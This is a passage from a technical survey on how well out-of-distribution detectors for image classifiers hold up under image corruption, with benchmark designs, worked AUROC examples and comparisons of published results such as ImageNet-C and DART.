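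Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) argue in *Expecting The Unexpected* for flagging images that a classifier may mislabel. Raising a warning may be easier than giving the right label. A post-hoc detector also leaves the classifier's accuracy on clean images unchanged, whereas training for robustness may reduce it, though they note that researchers disagree about this. Some images also have no single correct label. In their example, a system that looks for dangerous objects labels a photo of a knife and a hat as "hat" and passes it as safe. Similarly, a photo may be too blurred for anyone to name the animal's breed. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on vision-based aircraft landing, gives the general reason for such warnings: networks tend to do well on data like their training data and worse on other data.

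Ink markings on medical photographs can lower a classifier's accuracy even though they don't change the diagnosis, just as blur doesn't change the breed. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions using photos without ink. Accuracy was 20 points lower on photos with purple ink and 9 points lower on photos with black ink. The metadata doesn't record which photos contain ink, so only a detector that works on the image itself could give a warning.

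This evidence supports flagging photos with purple ink, but less strongly than it first appears. Ink may not account for the whole drop in accuracy, because the inked photos show different lesions from the others and clinicians may mark the harder cases. A drop of 20 points also means about 20 extra errors per hundred photos, so a clinic that reviewed every inked photo would spend most of its effort on photos that the classifier got right or would have got wrong without the ink.

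The same mark can also need different treatment in different tasks. In photos of pills, Anthony and colleagues count ink as a new kind of defect, which makes it a semantic shift. An operator therefore has to base the policy on how each corruption affects the correct label, rather than on a list of corruption types.

Under failure detection, a compromise between accepting and flagging, the detector should flag an input only if the classifier gets it wrong. It should accept a blurred beagle labelled "beagle" and flag a sharp beagle labelled "basset hound". It should always flag a cat, because every available label is wrong. This policy comes closest to what most operators care about, since a correct label needs no review.

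It is also hard to achieve, because the detector has to predict the classifier's mistakes. MSP does this only if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong, and that can stop being true under shift. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) studied a classifier that separates normal from abnormal brain recordings. Its accuracy on OOD recordings fell almost to chance, yet MSP gave ID and OOD recordings similar scores. SITN, a generative method, separated them very well. The paper concludes that MSP reflects the classifier's uncertainty and is unsuitable for OOD detection, and presents a decision diagram that uses both kinds of signal. The similar MSP scores are also a problem for failure detection, because they don't reflect the drop in accuracy.

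The dispute arises partly because the groups have different amounts of damage in mind. Yang and colleagues are thinking of X-rays that another hospital uses every day. Guille-Escuret and colleagues applied every corruption at severity 5, the heaviest level, because they wanted cases where robustness is difficult. Each policy can be right for the images its group chose. A sensible default for the dog classifier is to accept damage that barely affects its accuracy, flag photos in which a person couldn't name the breed, and aim for failure detection in between.

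### Whether classifier-based scores can do the job

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt that scores from an ordinary classifier suit any kind of OOD detection. Distance scores measure how far an input's features are from the training features. MSP and energy measure how unsure the network is about which known class to pick. Neither kind of score measures whether the input came from a different distribution. In their simplest experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, which training had not required it to distinguish from cats, the dogs' features were very close to the cats', and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

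To test whether larger networks avoid this, they trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on features from both ID and OOD images, although a real detector has no OOD images to train on. They treated the oracle's error as irreducible. On a hard ImageNet test, that error was still above 5% for a very large network with internet-scale pretraining. Most detectors did worse than the oracle, partly because they used irrelevant features. Keeping only the feature directions most useful for a given OOD set raised Mahalanobis's AUROC by more than ten points on average, but directions that helped on one set could hurt on another.

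The oracle's error is not necessarily irreducible, because the oracle is linear and uses only the last layer's features. A nonlinear detector or one that uses earlier layers could do better. Earlier layers seem to matter for corruption. In tests by Guille-Escuret and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer separated corrupted from clean images with an AUROC of 83.3% at the last layer and 95.6% when averaged over all layers.

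Two later papers support much of the diagnosis but limit the conclusions that follow from it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes itself as complementary to Li and colleagues and finds the same gap between detectors and an oracle on other data. But it also traces one benchmark's bad results to a class that appeared in both the training data and the OOD set. Fixing this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%, so not every failure is a limit of the method. *MOOD* (2026), on predicting the properties of materials, tried a similar supervised probe on five tasks. On three, even the probe was at chance, so no choice of score would have helped. Yet detectors separated ID from OOD inputs better in settings where the model's prediction errors grew more. A detector can therefore be useful for warning about failures even if it measures something other than whether an input is OOD.

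Li and colleagues argue that a detector should accept mildly corrupted images. Designers build image networks to give the same prediction when only appearance changes, so using those predictions to detect such a change conflicts with the design. Training for detection can also reduce accuracy on covariate-shifted images, by over 10% in their tests of outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about a collection of OOD images. An operator who wants to flag blur should therefore consider a separate image-quality check and use the OOD detector only to find objects from new classes.

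### Four designs for the test

The evaluator can add corruption to different sides of the comparison, and each choice answers a different question.

| Design | Should pass | Should get a flag | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt only ID | corrupted dogs | clean cats | Does damage make known classes look new? |
| Corrupt only OOD | clean dogs | corrupted cats | Does damage make new classes look familiar? |
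| Corrupt both | corrupted dogs | corrupted cats | Can the detector find new classes when every image has the same damage? |
| Corrupted ID as the target | clean dogs | corrupted dogs | Does the detector notice damage? |

A full-spectrum test corrupts ID images but usually includes clean ones as well. Some benchmarks also corrupt OOD images. In the object benchmark of Yang and colleagues, corrupted CIFAR-10 images count as ID, clean CIFAR-100 images as near-OOD and corrupted CIFAR-100 images as far-OOD. Corruption alone therefore moves the same hundred classes from near-OOD to far-OOD. A far-OOD result partly reflects the detector's response to corruption, so it is worth computing results for each pairing of ID and OOD sets separately.

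Corrupting only the OOD images is the easiest design to misread. A detector that responds to blur will get a high AUROC even if it can't tell a cat from a dog, because only the OOD images are blurred. The design makes sense where known inputs come from a controlled source, such as a fixed camera on a production line, and unfamiliar inputs don't. It can also expose dangerous cases where corruption makes an unfamiliar input look normal.

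When corrupted ID images are the target, the test contains no new classes, so a good result doesn't show that the detector can recognize them. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses this design and treats each corruption as a separate OOD family. Guille-Escuret and colleagues use it in two versions in their benchmark, BROAD. In the first, the detector must separate all corrupted images from clean ones. In the second, which they call error detection, it must separate corrupted images that the classifier gets wrong from clean images that it gets right.

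Error detection in this sense only partly tests the failure-detection policy. It leaves out corrupted images that the classifier labels correctly, so a detector that flagged every blurred photo would get a perfect score. A full test would put all correctly labelled dogs, blurred or not, in one group and all wrongly labelled dogs plus the cats in the other.

All four designs use the same four sets of detector scores, on clean dogs, clean cats, corrupted dogs and corrupted cats. Once an evaluator has these scores, computing the results for all four designs takes seconds. Some designs make the detector look better than others do, so a paper that reports only one gives an incomplete picture.

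### How one shift in scores gives different results

An invented detector shows how large the differences can be. Suppose its scores on clean dogs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and its scores on clean cats follow N(3,1). With a threshold of 1.645, it flags 5% of the dogs and misses 9% of the cats. When both spreads equal 1, the AUROC depends only on the distance between the two means:

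$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{OOD}} - \mu_{\text{ID}}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of 3 gives 98.3%.

Now suppose that blur adds 1 to every score, for dogs and cats alike, and that the operator keeps the threshold at 1.645.

| Test | AUROC | Flagged but should pass | Passed but should get a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 98.3% | 5% | 9% |
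| Corrupt only ID | 92.1% | 26% | 9% |
| Corrupt only OOD | 99.8% | 5% | 1% |
| Corrupt both | 98.3% | 26% | 1% |
| Corrupted ID as the target | 76.0% | 5% | 74% |

The detector, the blur and the threshold are the same in every corrupted row, yet the AUROC ranges from 76.0% to 99.8%. Blurring both the in-distribution and the out-of-distribution images doesn't change the AUROC, because adding 1 to every score doesn't change any pair's order. But false alarms on dogs still rise from 5% to 26%, so someone has about five times as many to review. A paper could accurately report no loss of AUROC under blur for a detector that would produce more false alarms than its operator could review. A new threshold would undo this particular increase, but only if the operator knew that the images were blurred.

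In practice, blur may not affect both groups equally. Cats might already have unusual features, so blur might barely change their scores. If only the dogs' scores rise by 1, the AUROC falls to 92.1% even when the evaluator blurs both groups. A drop in AUROC in the joint test means that the two groups' scores have moved closer to each other or spread out within each group. If the false alarm rate changes while the AUROC stays steady, both groups' scores have shifted by a similar amount. The two problems need different remedies, so the evaluator should report both measures.

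The AUROC of a full-spectrum test also depends on its mix of images. If the test contains as many clean dogs as blurred ones, its AUROC is the average of 98.3% and 92.1%, or 95.2%. Adding more clean dogs would raise the AUROC without any change in how the detector handles blur.

A shift of 1 is not extreme. On BROAD's four corruptions at severity 5, MSP separated corrupted from clean images with an average AUROC of 78.6% on a vision transformer, which corresponds to a shift of about 1.1 under the same normality assumptions.

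Corruption can also lower scores. On the same transformer, Mahalanobis distance at the first block had an AUROC of 31.5%, so corrupted images usually scored lower than clean ones. If blur subtracted 1 from every score in the invented example, false alarms would drop to 0.4%, but the detector would miss 36% of the cats instead of 9%. An operator who watched only the number of flags would think the detector had improved, and the AUROC in the joint test would again stay at 98.3%.

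### Corruption types in ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Most corruption tests start from two public datasets. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C from the ImageNet-1K validation images and CIFAR-10-C from the CIFAR-10 test images. Each has 15 main corruption types at five severities, which gives 75 damaged versions of every image:

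- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

An operator should begin with the corruption types that its equipment produces. For the dog classifier, defocus, motion blur, low light and compression matter more than frosted glass. Low light usually brings noise as well, but the standard sets apply one corruption at a time, so the operator may have to generate that combination. Including at least one type from each group is still worthwhile, since a detector can handle blur and fail on noise. BROAD uses defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow and brightness, which cover only three of the four groups.

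The corruption test, like the test on clean images, should use the network that will be deployed. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the interaction between network and detector accounted for over 20% of the variance in OOD detection performance. The evaluator also needs to know which image alterations were used in training. If the network was trained on blurred photos, a test with the same blur shows how it handles familiar damage. In that case, the evaluator can use the four extra corruption types that come with ImageNet-C, which include speckle noise and spatter.

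### What counts as slight damage

Severity numbers look like a common scale, but they aren't one. The code that Hendrycks and Dietterich released uses different settings for the two datasets:

| Setting | CIFAR-10-C, severity 1 | CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | ImageNet-C, severity 1 | ImageNet-C, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of Gaussian noise, with pixel values from 0 to 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
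| JPEG quality | 80 | 40 | 25 | 7 |

The heaviest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C would fall between severities 1 and 2 in ImageNet-C. It may still do as much harm to a CIFAR image, which has only 32 × 32 pixels and little detail to lose. For JPEG compression, even severity 1 in ImageNet-C is stronger than what most phones and websites apply. An operator testing for ordinary uploads has to add milder levels, such as JPEG qualities of 80 and 60.

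Severities also differ between corruption types within one dataset. Brightness at severity 5 usually lowers a classifier's accuracy far less than Gaussian noise does at the same severity. "Slight" should therefore describe the damage's effect, not its severity number. One workable definition is that people can still name the breed in the damaged photos and the classifier's accuracy falls by no more than the operator can tolerate, say two points. The operator should fix that figure before running any detector, to avoid the temptation to call damage "heavy" wherever the detector does badly.

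This definition links the test to the choice of policy. If the damage is slight, every flag on a correctly labelled dog counts as a false alarm. If people can't name the breed, the operator may count flags as successes and report those images separately.

### Giving ID and OOD images the same treatment

In a joint-corruption test, the in-distribution and OOD images should differ only in what they show. Hendrycks and Dietterich cropped the ImageNet-C images to 224 × 224 pixels and re-saved them as JPEGs. If the OOD images haven't gone through the same steps, the detector may separate the two sets by their processing instead of their content.

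The safest approach is to start with the original clean images for both the known and unknown classes and process them all with one script. The script should resize and crop each image, apply the corruption, and then save every file in the same format. It should use the same settings for both sets and the same method for drawing random elements, such as noise or patches of frost. CIFAR-10-C has a ready-made counterpart in CIFAR-100-C, so these can serve as the known and unknown classes. For ImageNet, an evaluator can run the ImageNet-C code on NINCO.

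The order of corruption and resizing also matters. A three-pixel blur in a 4,000-pixel photo practically disappears when the photo is shrunk to 224 pixels, but the same blur is obvious if added after shrinking. Corrupting images at the network's input size makes the results comparable with published ones. To imitate a camera, the script should add blur and sensor noise at full resolution, before shrinking and compression. An operator may need both versions and should state which one produced each result.

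Keeping the clean copy of each image makes the comparison more precise. The evaluator can then measure how much blur changes each image's score, without the chance differences that arise when the clean and blurred sets show different dogs.

### Fixing settings and thresholds on clean data

The rule against tuning on the test images also applies to corruptions. The evaluator chooses $k$, the temperature, the network layer and every other setting on clean validation images, then keeps them fixed. The class means, covariance and stored neighbours used by distance scores also come from clean images and stay fixed. Guille-Escuret and colleagues roughly followed this rule by using ODIN's default settings and averaging Mahalanobis scores across layers with equal weights, though they acknowledge that ODIN's defaults came from earlier tuning on new classes.

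Anthony and colleagues tried 3,795 configurations of 40 detectors and, for each kind of mark, reported the configuration with the highest average performance on that mark. This suited their purpose, which was to show that even at their best settings, detectors find marks more easily when the colour resembles the lesion. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 77.0% for red ink, which resembles a lesion, and 63.6% for green, purple and black. But a clinic has to choose one setting in advance, so it should read these figures as upper limits. At some network layers, red ink was no easier to find than purple or black.

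Their proposed remedy is just as sensitive to its settings. They found directions in the features that respond strongly to the colour of a mark, and removed them before computing the distance. Removing five directions raised the AUROC on green, purple and black ink from 63.6% to 75.8%, while removing ten lowered it to 59.4%. They found the directions on photos with colour charts, which makes the test fairer than using ink for both steps. But an operator who chose to remove five after looking at the ink results would still overestimate the gain.

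The evaluator should also set the threshold on clean dogs that appear nowhere else in the test, for example so that it flags 5% of them, and use the same threshold on every corrupted set. In the invented example, recalculating the threshold on blurred dogs would move it from 1.645 to 2.645, and FPR95 with ID as the positive class would look the same as on clean images.

### Reporting results by type and severity

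Averaging over severities hides the level at which a detector becomes unusable. Suppose the scores in the invented example rise by 0.2, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 as severity goes from 1 to 5. False alarms are then 7%, 13%, 26%, 44% and 64%. The average, 31%, overstates the false alarm rate for slightly damaged uploads and understates it for heavily damaged ones. An operator who knows how common each level is can compute a weighted average, but only if the results for each level are reported separately.

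The results should therefore fill a grid, with a row for each corruption type and a column for each severity. Every cell needs these figures:

- the classifier's accuracy on the corrupted dogs;
- the share of corrupted dogs flagged at the fixed threshold, with separate shares for those the classifier labelled correctly and incorrectly;
- the share of corrupted cats missed at that threshold;
- the AUROC for corrupted dogs against corrupted cats.

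The grid should include the classifier's accuracy because it affects whether the detector's flags are useful. A detector that flags 40% of fog-corrupted dog images is a nuisance if the classifier labels 95% of those images correctly. The same flag rate is useful if the classifier gets half of the images wrong and most of the flags fall on its errors.

### Adding photographs from real cameras

Synthetic corruption lets an evaluator change one thing at a time. Anthony and colleagues used it to check their explanation of the ink results. They placed small squares on chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, and found that Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, it detected dark squares better. A collection of real X-rays could not have isolated the cause as clearly. But they stress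 that the squares were a diagnostic tool and don't represent conditions in a clinic.

Real cameras combine corruptions in ways that the standard sets leave out, such as a smeared lens in low light followed by the phone's own sharpening. An operator should therefore collect photos from the devices that users will have, with both known and unknown subjects from each device. If every blurred photo shows a dog and every sharp one shows a cat, the test measures sharpness instead of whether the detector can tell known subjects from unknown ones.

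Real data can also confound the test, as in the X-ray benchmark of Yang and colleagues. Its training images include both positive and negative cases, but the 132 and 243 images from its two outside sources are all positive. A change in scores could therefore come from the new machines or from the different mix of patients. Photographing the same subjects, such as dogs, with a clean lens and a dirty one would avoid this problem.

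Test sets are often small as well. Anthony and colleagues had 1,481 photos with purple ink alone, but only 22 with red ink alone. By a rough calculation, the sampling error of the red-ink AUROC is about six points. Their confidence intervals don't include this error because they describe variation over 25 trained networks. With 300 blurred dog photos from real phones, a measured false-alarm rate of 26% would be uncertain by about five points either way, which is precise enough to distinguish it from the 5% that the threshold was meant to give.

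## How much detection degrades under corruption

The main published comparisons don't break their results down by corruption type and severity. Most of them average over 15 types and report separate results only for the heaviest severity. They still show roughly how much detection degrades, which depends on which images the researchers corrupted, the network and the detection score.

### Corrupting only the known classes

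Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum test on ImageNet-1K kept the OOD images clean and added three kinds of shifted images to the ID set. These were 10,000 corrupted photos from ImageNet-C, drawn evenly from all 15 corruption types and five severities, 30,000 pictures in other styles, such as paintings and toys, from ImageNet-R, and 10,000 new photos from ImageNet-V2, collected by ImageNet's original method. On near-OOD sets, most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC. MSP's AUROC on a ResNet-50 fell from 76.0% to 60.8%.

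These figures pool the shifted images with 45,000 clean ones, which hides part of the damage. The AUROC of a pooled ID set is the average over its parts, weighted by size:

$$A_{\text{full}} = \frac{45\,A_{\text{clean}} + 50\,A_{\text{shifted}}}{95}$$

For MSP, this gives an AUROC of 47% on the shifted images alone, so a shifted image of a known class got a higher OOD score than a clean image of a new class slightly more than half the time. A threshold that catches half of the new-class images would also flag roughly half of the shifted known-class images.

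MOS, a training method that sorts the classes into broad groups and then picks a class within a group, had the smallest loss, from 72.85% to 66.17%. By the same calculation, it scores 60% on the shifted images alone. But it requires retraining, scores three points below MSP on clean images, and has a classification accuracy of 72.8%, compared with 76.2% for the standard network. On these numbers, MOS overtakes MSP once about a fifth of the known images are shifted, so an operator whose uploads are mostly clean would do worse by switching.

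Corruption can explain only part of these falls, because ImageNet-C makes up 10.5% of the ID images. Even if MSP had rated every corrupted photo as more likely to be OOD than every actual OOD image, that would account for eight of the 15 points it lost. If its AUROC on the corrupted photos were 50%, they would account for less than three. The other points come from restyled pictures and new photos. Slight corruption matters even less, since severities 1 and 2 supply about 4,000 of the 95,000 images. A detector that failed on all of them would lose only about three points.

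The drops also overstate the harm to an operator who wants to flag the classifier's errors. Accuracy on the pooled set is 54.4%, which implies about 35% on the shifted images alone. Under the failure-detection policy, flagging most of those images would be correct because the classifier gets them wrong.

On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues (2022) added two shifted sets to the ID side: CIFAR-10-C, at a severity their paper doesn't state, and 10,000 ImageNet photos of the same ten classes. They give no clean results for this benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues tested the same scores against the same two near-OOD sets, also with a ResNet-18. The networks came from separate training runs, so the differences below are approximate.

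| Score | Clean ID only, Zhang and colleagues | Shifted ID included, Yang and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 71.5% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 65.9% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 61.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 72.5% |

Energy and MSP perform about the same on clean images, but energy loses about five points more under corruption. Energy does better on FPR95, which here is the share of OOD images accepted. It accepted 82.7% of the near-OOD images, while MSP accepted 88.8%. At those rates, neither detector would be much use to an operator who needs to catch new objects.

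SEM, the score that Yang and colleagues designed to cancel out style, reached 75.7%. But cancelling out style also makes SEM miss some obvious outliers. At the threshold that passes 95% of the ID images, it accepted 99.7% of handwritten digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs. The paper's digit benchmark shows the same tradeoff. When a classifier of handwritten digits was tested on photographs of textures, MSP had an AUROC of 99.3% and SEM had 77.3%. After house numbers and a second collection of handwritten digits were added to the ID data, MSP dropped to 64.3% and SEM only to 74.5%, partly because SEM started lower.

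Chest X-rays from other hospitals produced a different ranking. On near-OOD images in that benchmark, MSP had an AUROC of 21.7%, energy 45.5%, Mahalanobis 80.0% and SEM 97.2%. Mahalanobis and SEM, the two scores that use a record of the training features, did far better than the others. The test involves a real change of machines instead of a synthetic corruption, but it has few outside X-rays, all from positive cases. Yang and colleagues also give no clean baseline, so some of MSP's failure may have causes other than the change of hospital.

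### Corrupting only the new classes

The CIFAR-10 benchmark also allows a comparison in which only the OOD data changes. Its OOD sets include both CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-100-C, and the ID data is the same mixture for both.

| Score | Clean CIFAR-100 as OOD | CIFAR-100-C as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.2% | 74.1% |
| Energy | 63.9% | 68.4% |
| ODIN | 60.3% | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 72.1% | 68.1% |
| SEM | 74.7% | 78.9% |

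For four of the five scores, corruption made the new classes easier to detect. If a test corrupted only the OOD images, these detectors' results would be four to seven points higher because of the corruption.

Mahalanobis showed the opposite pattern, so corruption must have moved some CIFAR-100 images closer to the stored class centres. Its FPR95 hardly changed, from 86.3% to 85.5%, so the loss occurs at lower thresholds, where more of the corrupted images have scores as low as those of ordinary ID images. This is the dangerous kind of error for the dog classifier, because the detector would accept a blurred photo of a cat that it might have rejected in a sharp one. Users of a distance score should check corrupted OOD images for unusually low scores as well as corrupted ID images for high ones.

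### Corrupting both sides

Fog or a dirty lens usually affects every photo a camera takes, whatever the photo shows. Lee and colleagues (2026) reproduced this by applying each of the 15 standard corruptions at severity 5 to both ID and OOD images. They were testing DART, a detector that updates its reference from incoming images, and compared it with 19 existing detectors. The table gives the AUROC in percent on clean images, then on corrupted ones, averaged over five OOD sets. RegNetY-16GF is a large convolutional network, and the CIFAR-100 network is a small WideResNet.

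| Score | ImageNet, RegNetY | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9 → 72.8 | 84.4 → 61.7 | 75.3 → 61.6 |
| Energy | 85.5 → 76.2 | 89.6 → 60.8 | 76.8 → 64.3 |
| ODIN | 81.9 → 80.0 | 73.2 → 86.5 | 69.5 → 64.5 |
| GradNorm | 57.3 → 77.4 | 87.1 → 76.4 | 43.6 → 50.7 |
| ReAct | 70.7 → 64.0 | 90.4 → 65.3 | 76.1 → 62.1 |
| ASH (pruning version) | 85.8 → 76.4 | 93.4 → 63.7 | 76.8 → 65.2 |
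| ViM | 87.6 → 30.3 | 87.6 → 21.0 | 75.6 → 62.9 |
| KNN | 75.9 → 37.8 | 88.1 → 58.8 | 81.2 → 65.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.6 → 26.3 | 89.0 → 22.2 | 70.0 → 59.2 |
| Mahalanobis, unit-length features | 90.5 → 62.0 | 92.9 → 75.9 | 75.5 → 63.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 91.0 → 50.7 | 85.0 → 46.6 | 82.5 → 64.7 |

Under corruption, MSP falls from 86.9% to 72.8%, which is a larger drop than it may look. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the distance between the two means shrinks by nearly half, from 1.6 standard deviations to 0.9.

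Performance on clean images poorly predicted performance on corrupted ones. Among the 16 scores that use a single layer and don't adapt to incoming images, the four best on clean images with RegNetY ranked tenth to thirteenth on corrupted ones. Relative Mahalanobis had the highest clean AUROC of all and fell to chance under corruption. It is still a reasonable default for clean photos, but shortlisting only the best detectors on clean images could exclude every detector that still works under heavy corruption.

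ODIN's average loss on RegNetY was unusually small, at two points, because gains on two OOD sets nearly cancelled a large loss on another. It fell from 82.1% to 59.9% on ImageNet-O, which comes from the same parent collection as ImageNet-1K, but rose by seven points on Places and SUN, two sets of scene photographs. ODIN also needs a gradient step for every image. According to Lee and colleagues, this step takes three times the computation of an ordinary forward pass, in addition to the pass itself.

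The rises in AUROC need an explanation before anyone counts them in a detector's favour. In Lee and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, ODIN's AUROC for iNaturalist plants was 51.1% on clean images and 92.2% on corrupted ones. Heavy damage removes detail, so it shouldn't make a plant easier to tell from a thousand known classes. The clean figure also conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' results, where ODIN averaged 89.5% over iNaturalist and two other far-OOD sets, also on a ResNet-50. If ODIN had scored 51.1% on iNaturalist there, the other two sets would have had to average more than 100%. Lee and colleagues may have used settings that didn't suit clean images. In another of their tests, on a mixture of snow and JPEG compression, ODIN reached 97.4%, far above its own clean average. Such large improvements probably come from a difference in how corruption affects the in-distribution and out-of-distribution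 sets, and that difference may not exist in an operator's photos.

GradNorm, which measures the size of a gradient inside the network, detects better under corruption on RegNetY and worse on ResNet-50, ending at about 77% on both. The improvement on RegNetY reflects a low score on clean images, 57.3%, which is close to chance.

On CIFAR-100, the scores end up closer together after corruption. All 11 in the table lie between 50% and 66%, and ten are at 59% or higher, so choosing a different score would gain an operator only a few points. Two small transformers that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 lost even more. MSP dropped from 79.8% to 57.0% on ViT-Tiny and from 84.3% to 63.4% on Swin-T. Mahalanobis distance with unit-length features did better on both, at 66.3% and 69.8%.

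All of these figures measure how well a detector ranks images that have the same corruption. Lee and colleagues also report FPR95, but they calculate it separately for each batch of 100 ID and 100 OOD images, so the threshold changes with the corruption. Their results don't show how many false alarms a threshold set on clean images would produce on corrupted ones.

### Why a stored reference can mislead

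Lee and colleagues highlight scores that rely on a record of the training data. This record usually helps on clean images, but on heavily corrupted ImageNet images, several of these scores fall far below 50%, meaning they usually rank known objects as more suspicious than new ones.

For example, suppose a network has a single feature, which is around 0 for clean dogs and around −3 for clean cats, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The detector's OOD score is the distance from the mean for clean dogs. Blur adds the same amount to the feature for every image.

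| Amount that blur adds to the feature | AUROC of the distance score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7% |
| 0.5 | 90.7% |
| 1 | 75.1% |
| 1.5 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 24.9% |
| 3 | 3.3% |

When blur adds 3 to the feature, the cats move to where the training dogs were and the dogs move three units away, so the detector accepts the cats and flags the dogs. The two groups are still as far apart as before, so a score that used the feature directly, with low values counting as OOD, would keep an AUROC of 98.3% at every level of blur.

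The effect depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. If blur subtracted 1 from the feature instead of adding it, the distance score's AUROC would rise to 98.3%. The same detector can therefore improve under one corruption and degrade sharply under another. A fixed change to every feature can change AUROC, unlike the earlier example, where blur added a fixed amount to every score.

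Lee and colleagues found signs of the same pattern in real features, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Using the true labels, they drew a line from the average OOD features to the average ID features under each corruption and scored images by their position relative to those two averages. This gave a high AUROC on both clean and corrupted images. A deployed detector couldn't use this method because it doesn't have those labels, but the result suggests that much of the information that separates known from new classes survives the corruption and that the old reference point makes it hard to use.

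ViM's result fits this explanation. On the corrupted RegNetY images, energy alone has an AUROC of 76.2%, but ViM has 30.3%, so the feature residual that ViM adds to energy must be reversing the order. ViM uses clean training images to set the balance between the two, so if corruption enlarges the residual, the residual outweighs the energy.

The length of the feature vector seems to cause much of the degradation. Scaling every vector to length one raises the corrupted AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 26.3% to 62.0% on RegNetY and from 22.2% to 75.9% on ResNet-50. For the relative version, it raises AUROC from 50.7% to 55.5% on RegNetY and from 46.6% to 64.7% on ResNet-50. On clean images, scaling lowers the relative version's AUROC on RegNetY by only 1.3 points. The scaled versions are therefore a reasonable first choice for an operator who expects heavy corruption.

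Scaling features to unit length doesn't fully solve the problem, since KNN already does this and still falls to 37.8% on RegNetY. But scores that use a stored record of the training data can still outperform those that don't. On the corrupted ResNet-50 images, the scaled Mahalanobis distance beats MSP by 14 points, and NNGuide, which combines distances to stored training images with the classifier's confidence, beats it by 16. On the X-rays from other hospitals, only the scores with a stored record worked. The advice to avoid stored statistics under covariate shift is therefore broader than this evidence supports.

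### Whether the two corrupted sets match

An AUROC of 20% or 30% can also result from how the test is set up. If the ID images are more heavily damaged than the OOD images, a detector that responds to damage will rank the ID images as more likely to be OOD. On one pair of sets, DART had an AUROC of 90.4% when both had severity 5, and 0.3% when the OOD images had only severity 1.

Two sets both labeled "severity 5" can differ in this way, since shrinking a photo after adding noise or blur, instead of before, removes much of the damage. Lee and colleagues say in their appendix that they applied severity 5 to both the ID and OOD test images, but they don't give the size of the images at that point or say whether they used the public ImageNet-C files for the ID side. We therefore can't tell from their description whether the two sets were mismatched.

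The pattern across datasets gives some reason to suspect that image size affects these results. On RegNetY, ViM's AUROC on corrupted images was 18.9% for iNaturalist, 23.5% for SUN, 25.7% for Places and 29.3% for Textures. It was 54.0% for ImageNet-O, the only set from the same parent collection as the ID images. AUROC falls below 50% only where the ID and OOD images come from different sources, which may also differ in image size. On CIFAR-100, where every image is 32 pixels wide, ViM's AUROC on the WideResNet stays at 62.9%.

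Other results suggest that a mismatch is not the whole explanation. On ResNet-50, ViM fell to 38.9% even on ImageNet-O. On CIFAR-100 with Swin-T, it fell from 66.3% to 45.8%, although all the original images have the same size. The WideResNet is also a special case because its training included AugMix, which may have protected its features from this kind of change.

The most cautious reading uses only ImageNet-O, where heavy corruption lowers ViM on RegNetY from 93.8% to about chance and no detector in the comparison exceeds 67%. For an operator, neither 54% nor 19% is usable. Reversing the sign of the score wouldn't help. It would raise ViM's average on corrupted images from 30% to 70%, but lower its 88% on clean images to 12%.

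A tester can check for a mismatch without a detector by measuring how much each corruption changes the ID and OOD images, for example in average sharpness or pixel values. If the ID images change much more, the script has probably treated the two sets differently. A small difference is normal because blur removes more from photos with more fine detail. It also helps to run the corruption on a held-out set from the same source as the ID images, such as ImageNet-O for ImageNet.

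### When damage is what the detector should find

An operator who wants to flag damaged images needs a score that changes when an image is damaged. Classifier-based scores detect even heavy corruption only moderately well, as the MSP result of Guille-Escuret and colleagues showed.

Simple statistics of an image's appearance may do better. Yang and colleagues (2022) tested the first-layer part of SEM on its own. With clean handwritten digits as the ID set, this score separated them from each of six other image collections with an AUROC of at least 99.8%. When other styles of digit were added to the ID set, its near-OOD average dropped to 70.3%, because it measured how the images looked rather than whether they showed a digit. That makes it a poor detector of new classes but a promising basis for a separate quality check. The collections in this test differ far more from one another than a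 sharp photo differs from a slightly blurred one, so an operator would still have to measure how sensitive the score is to ordinary corruption.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, examined how much ordinary detectors respond to appearance rather than class. They built a set of 31,807 images from 637 classes outside ImageNet-1K, all taken from its parent collection to keep the style of photography much the same. They compared this set with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles. To make the comparison fair, they divided each set into 100 groups by distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a separate network trained without labels on a different photo collection.

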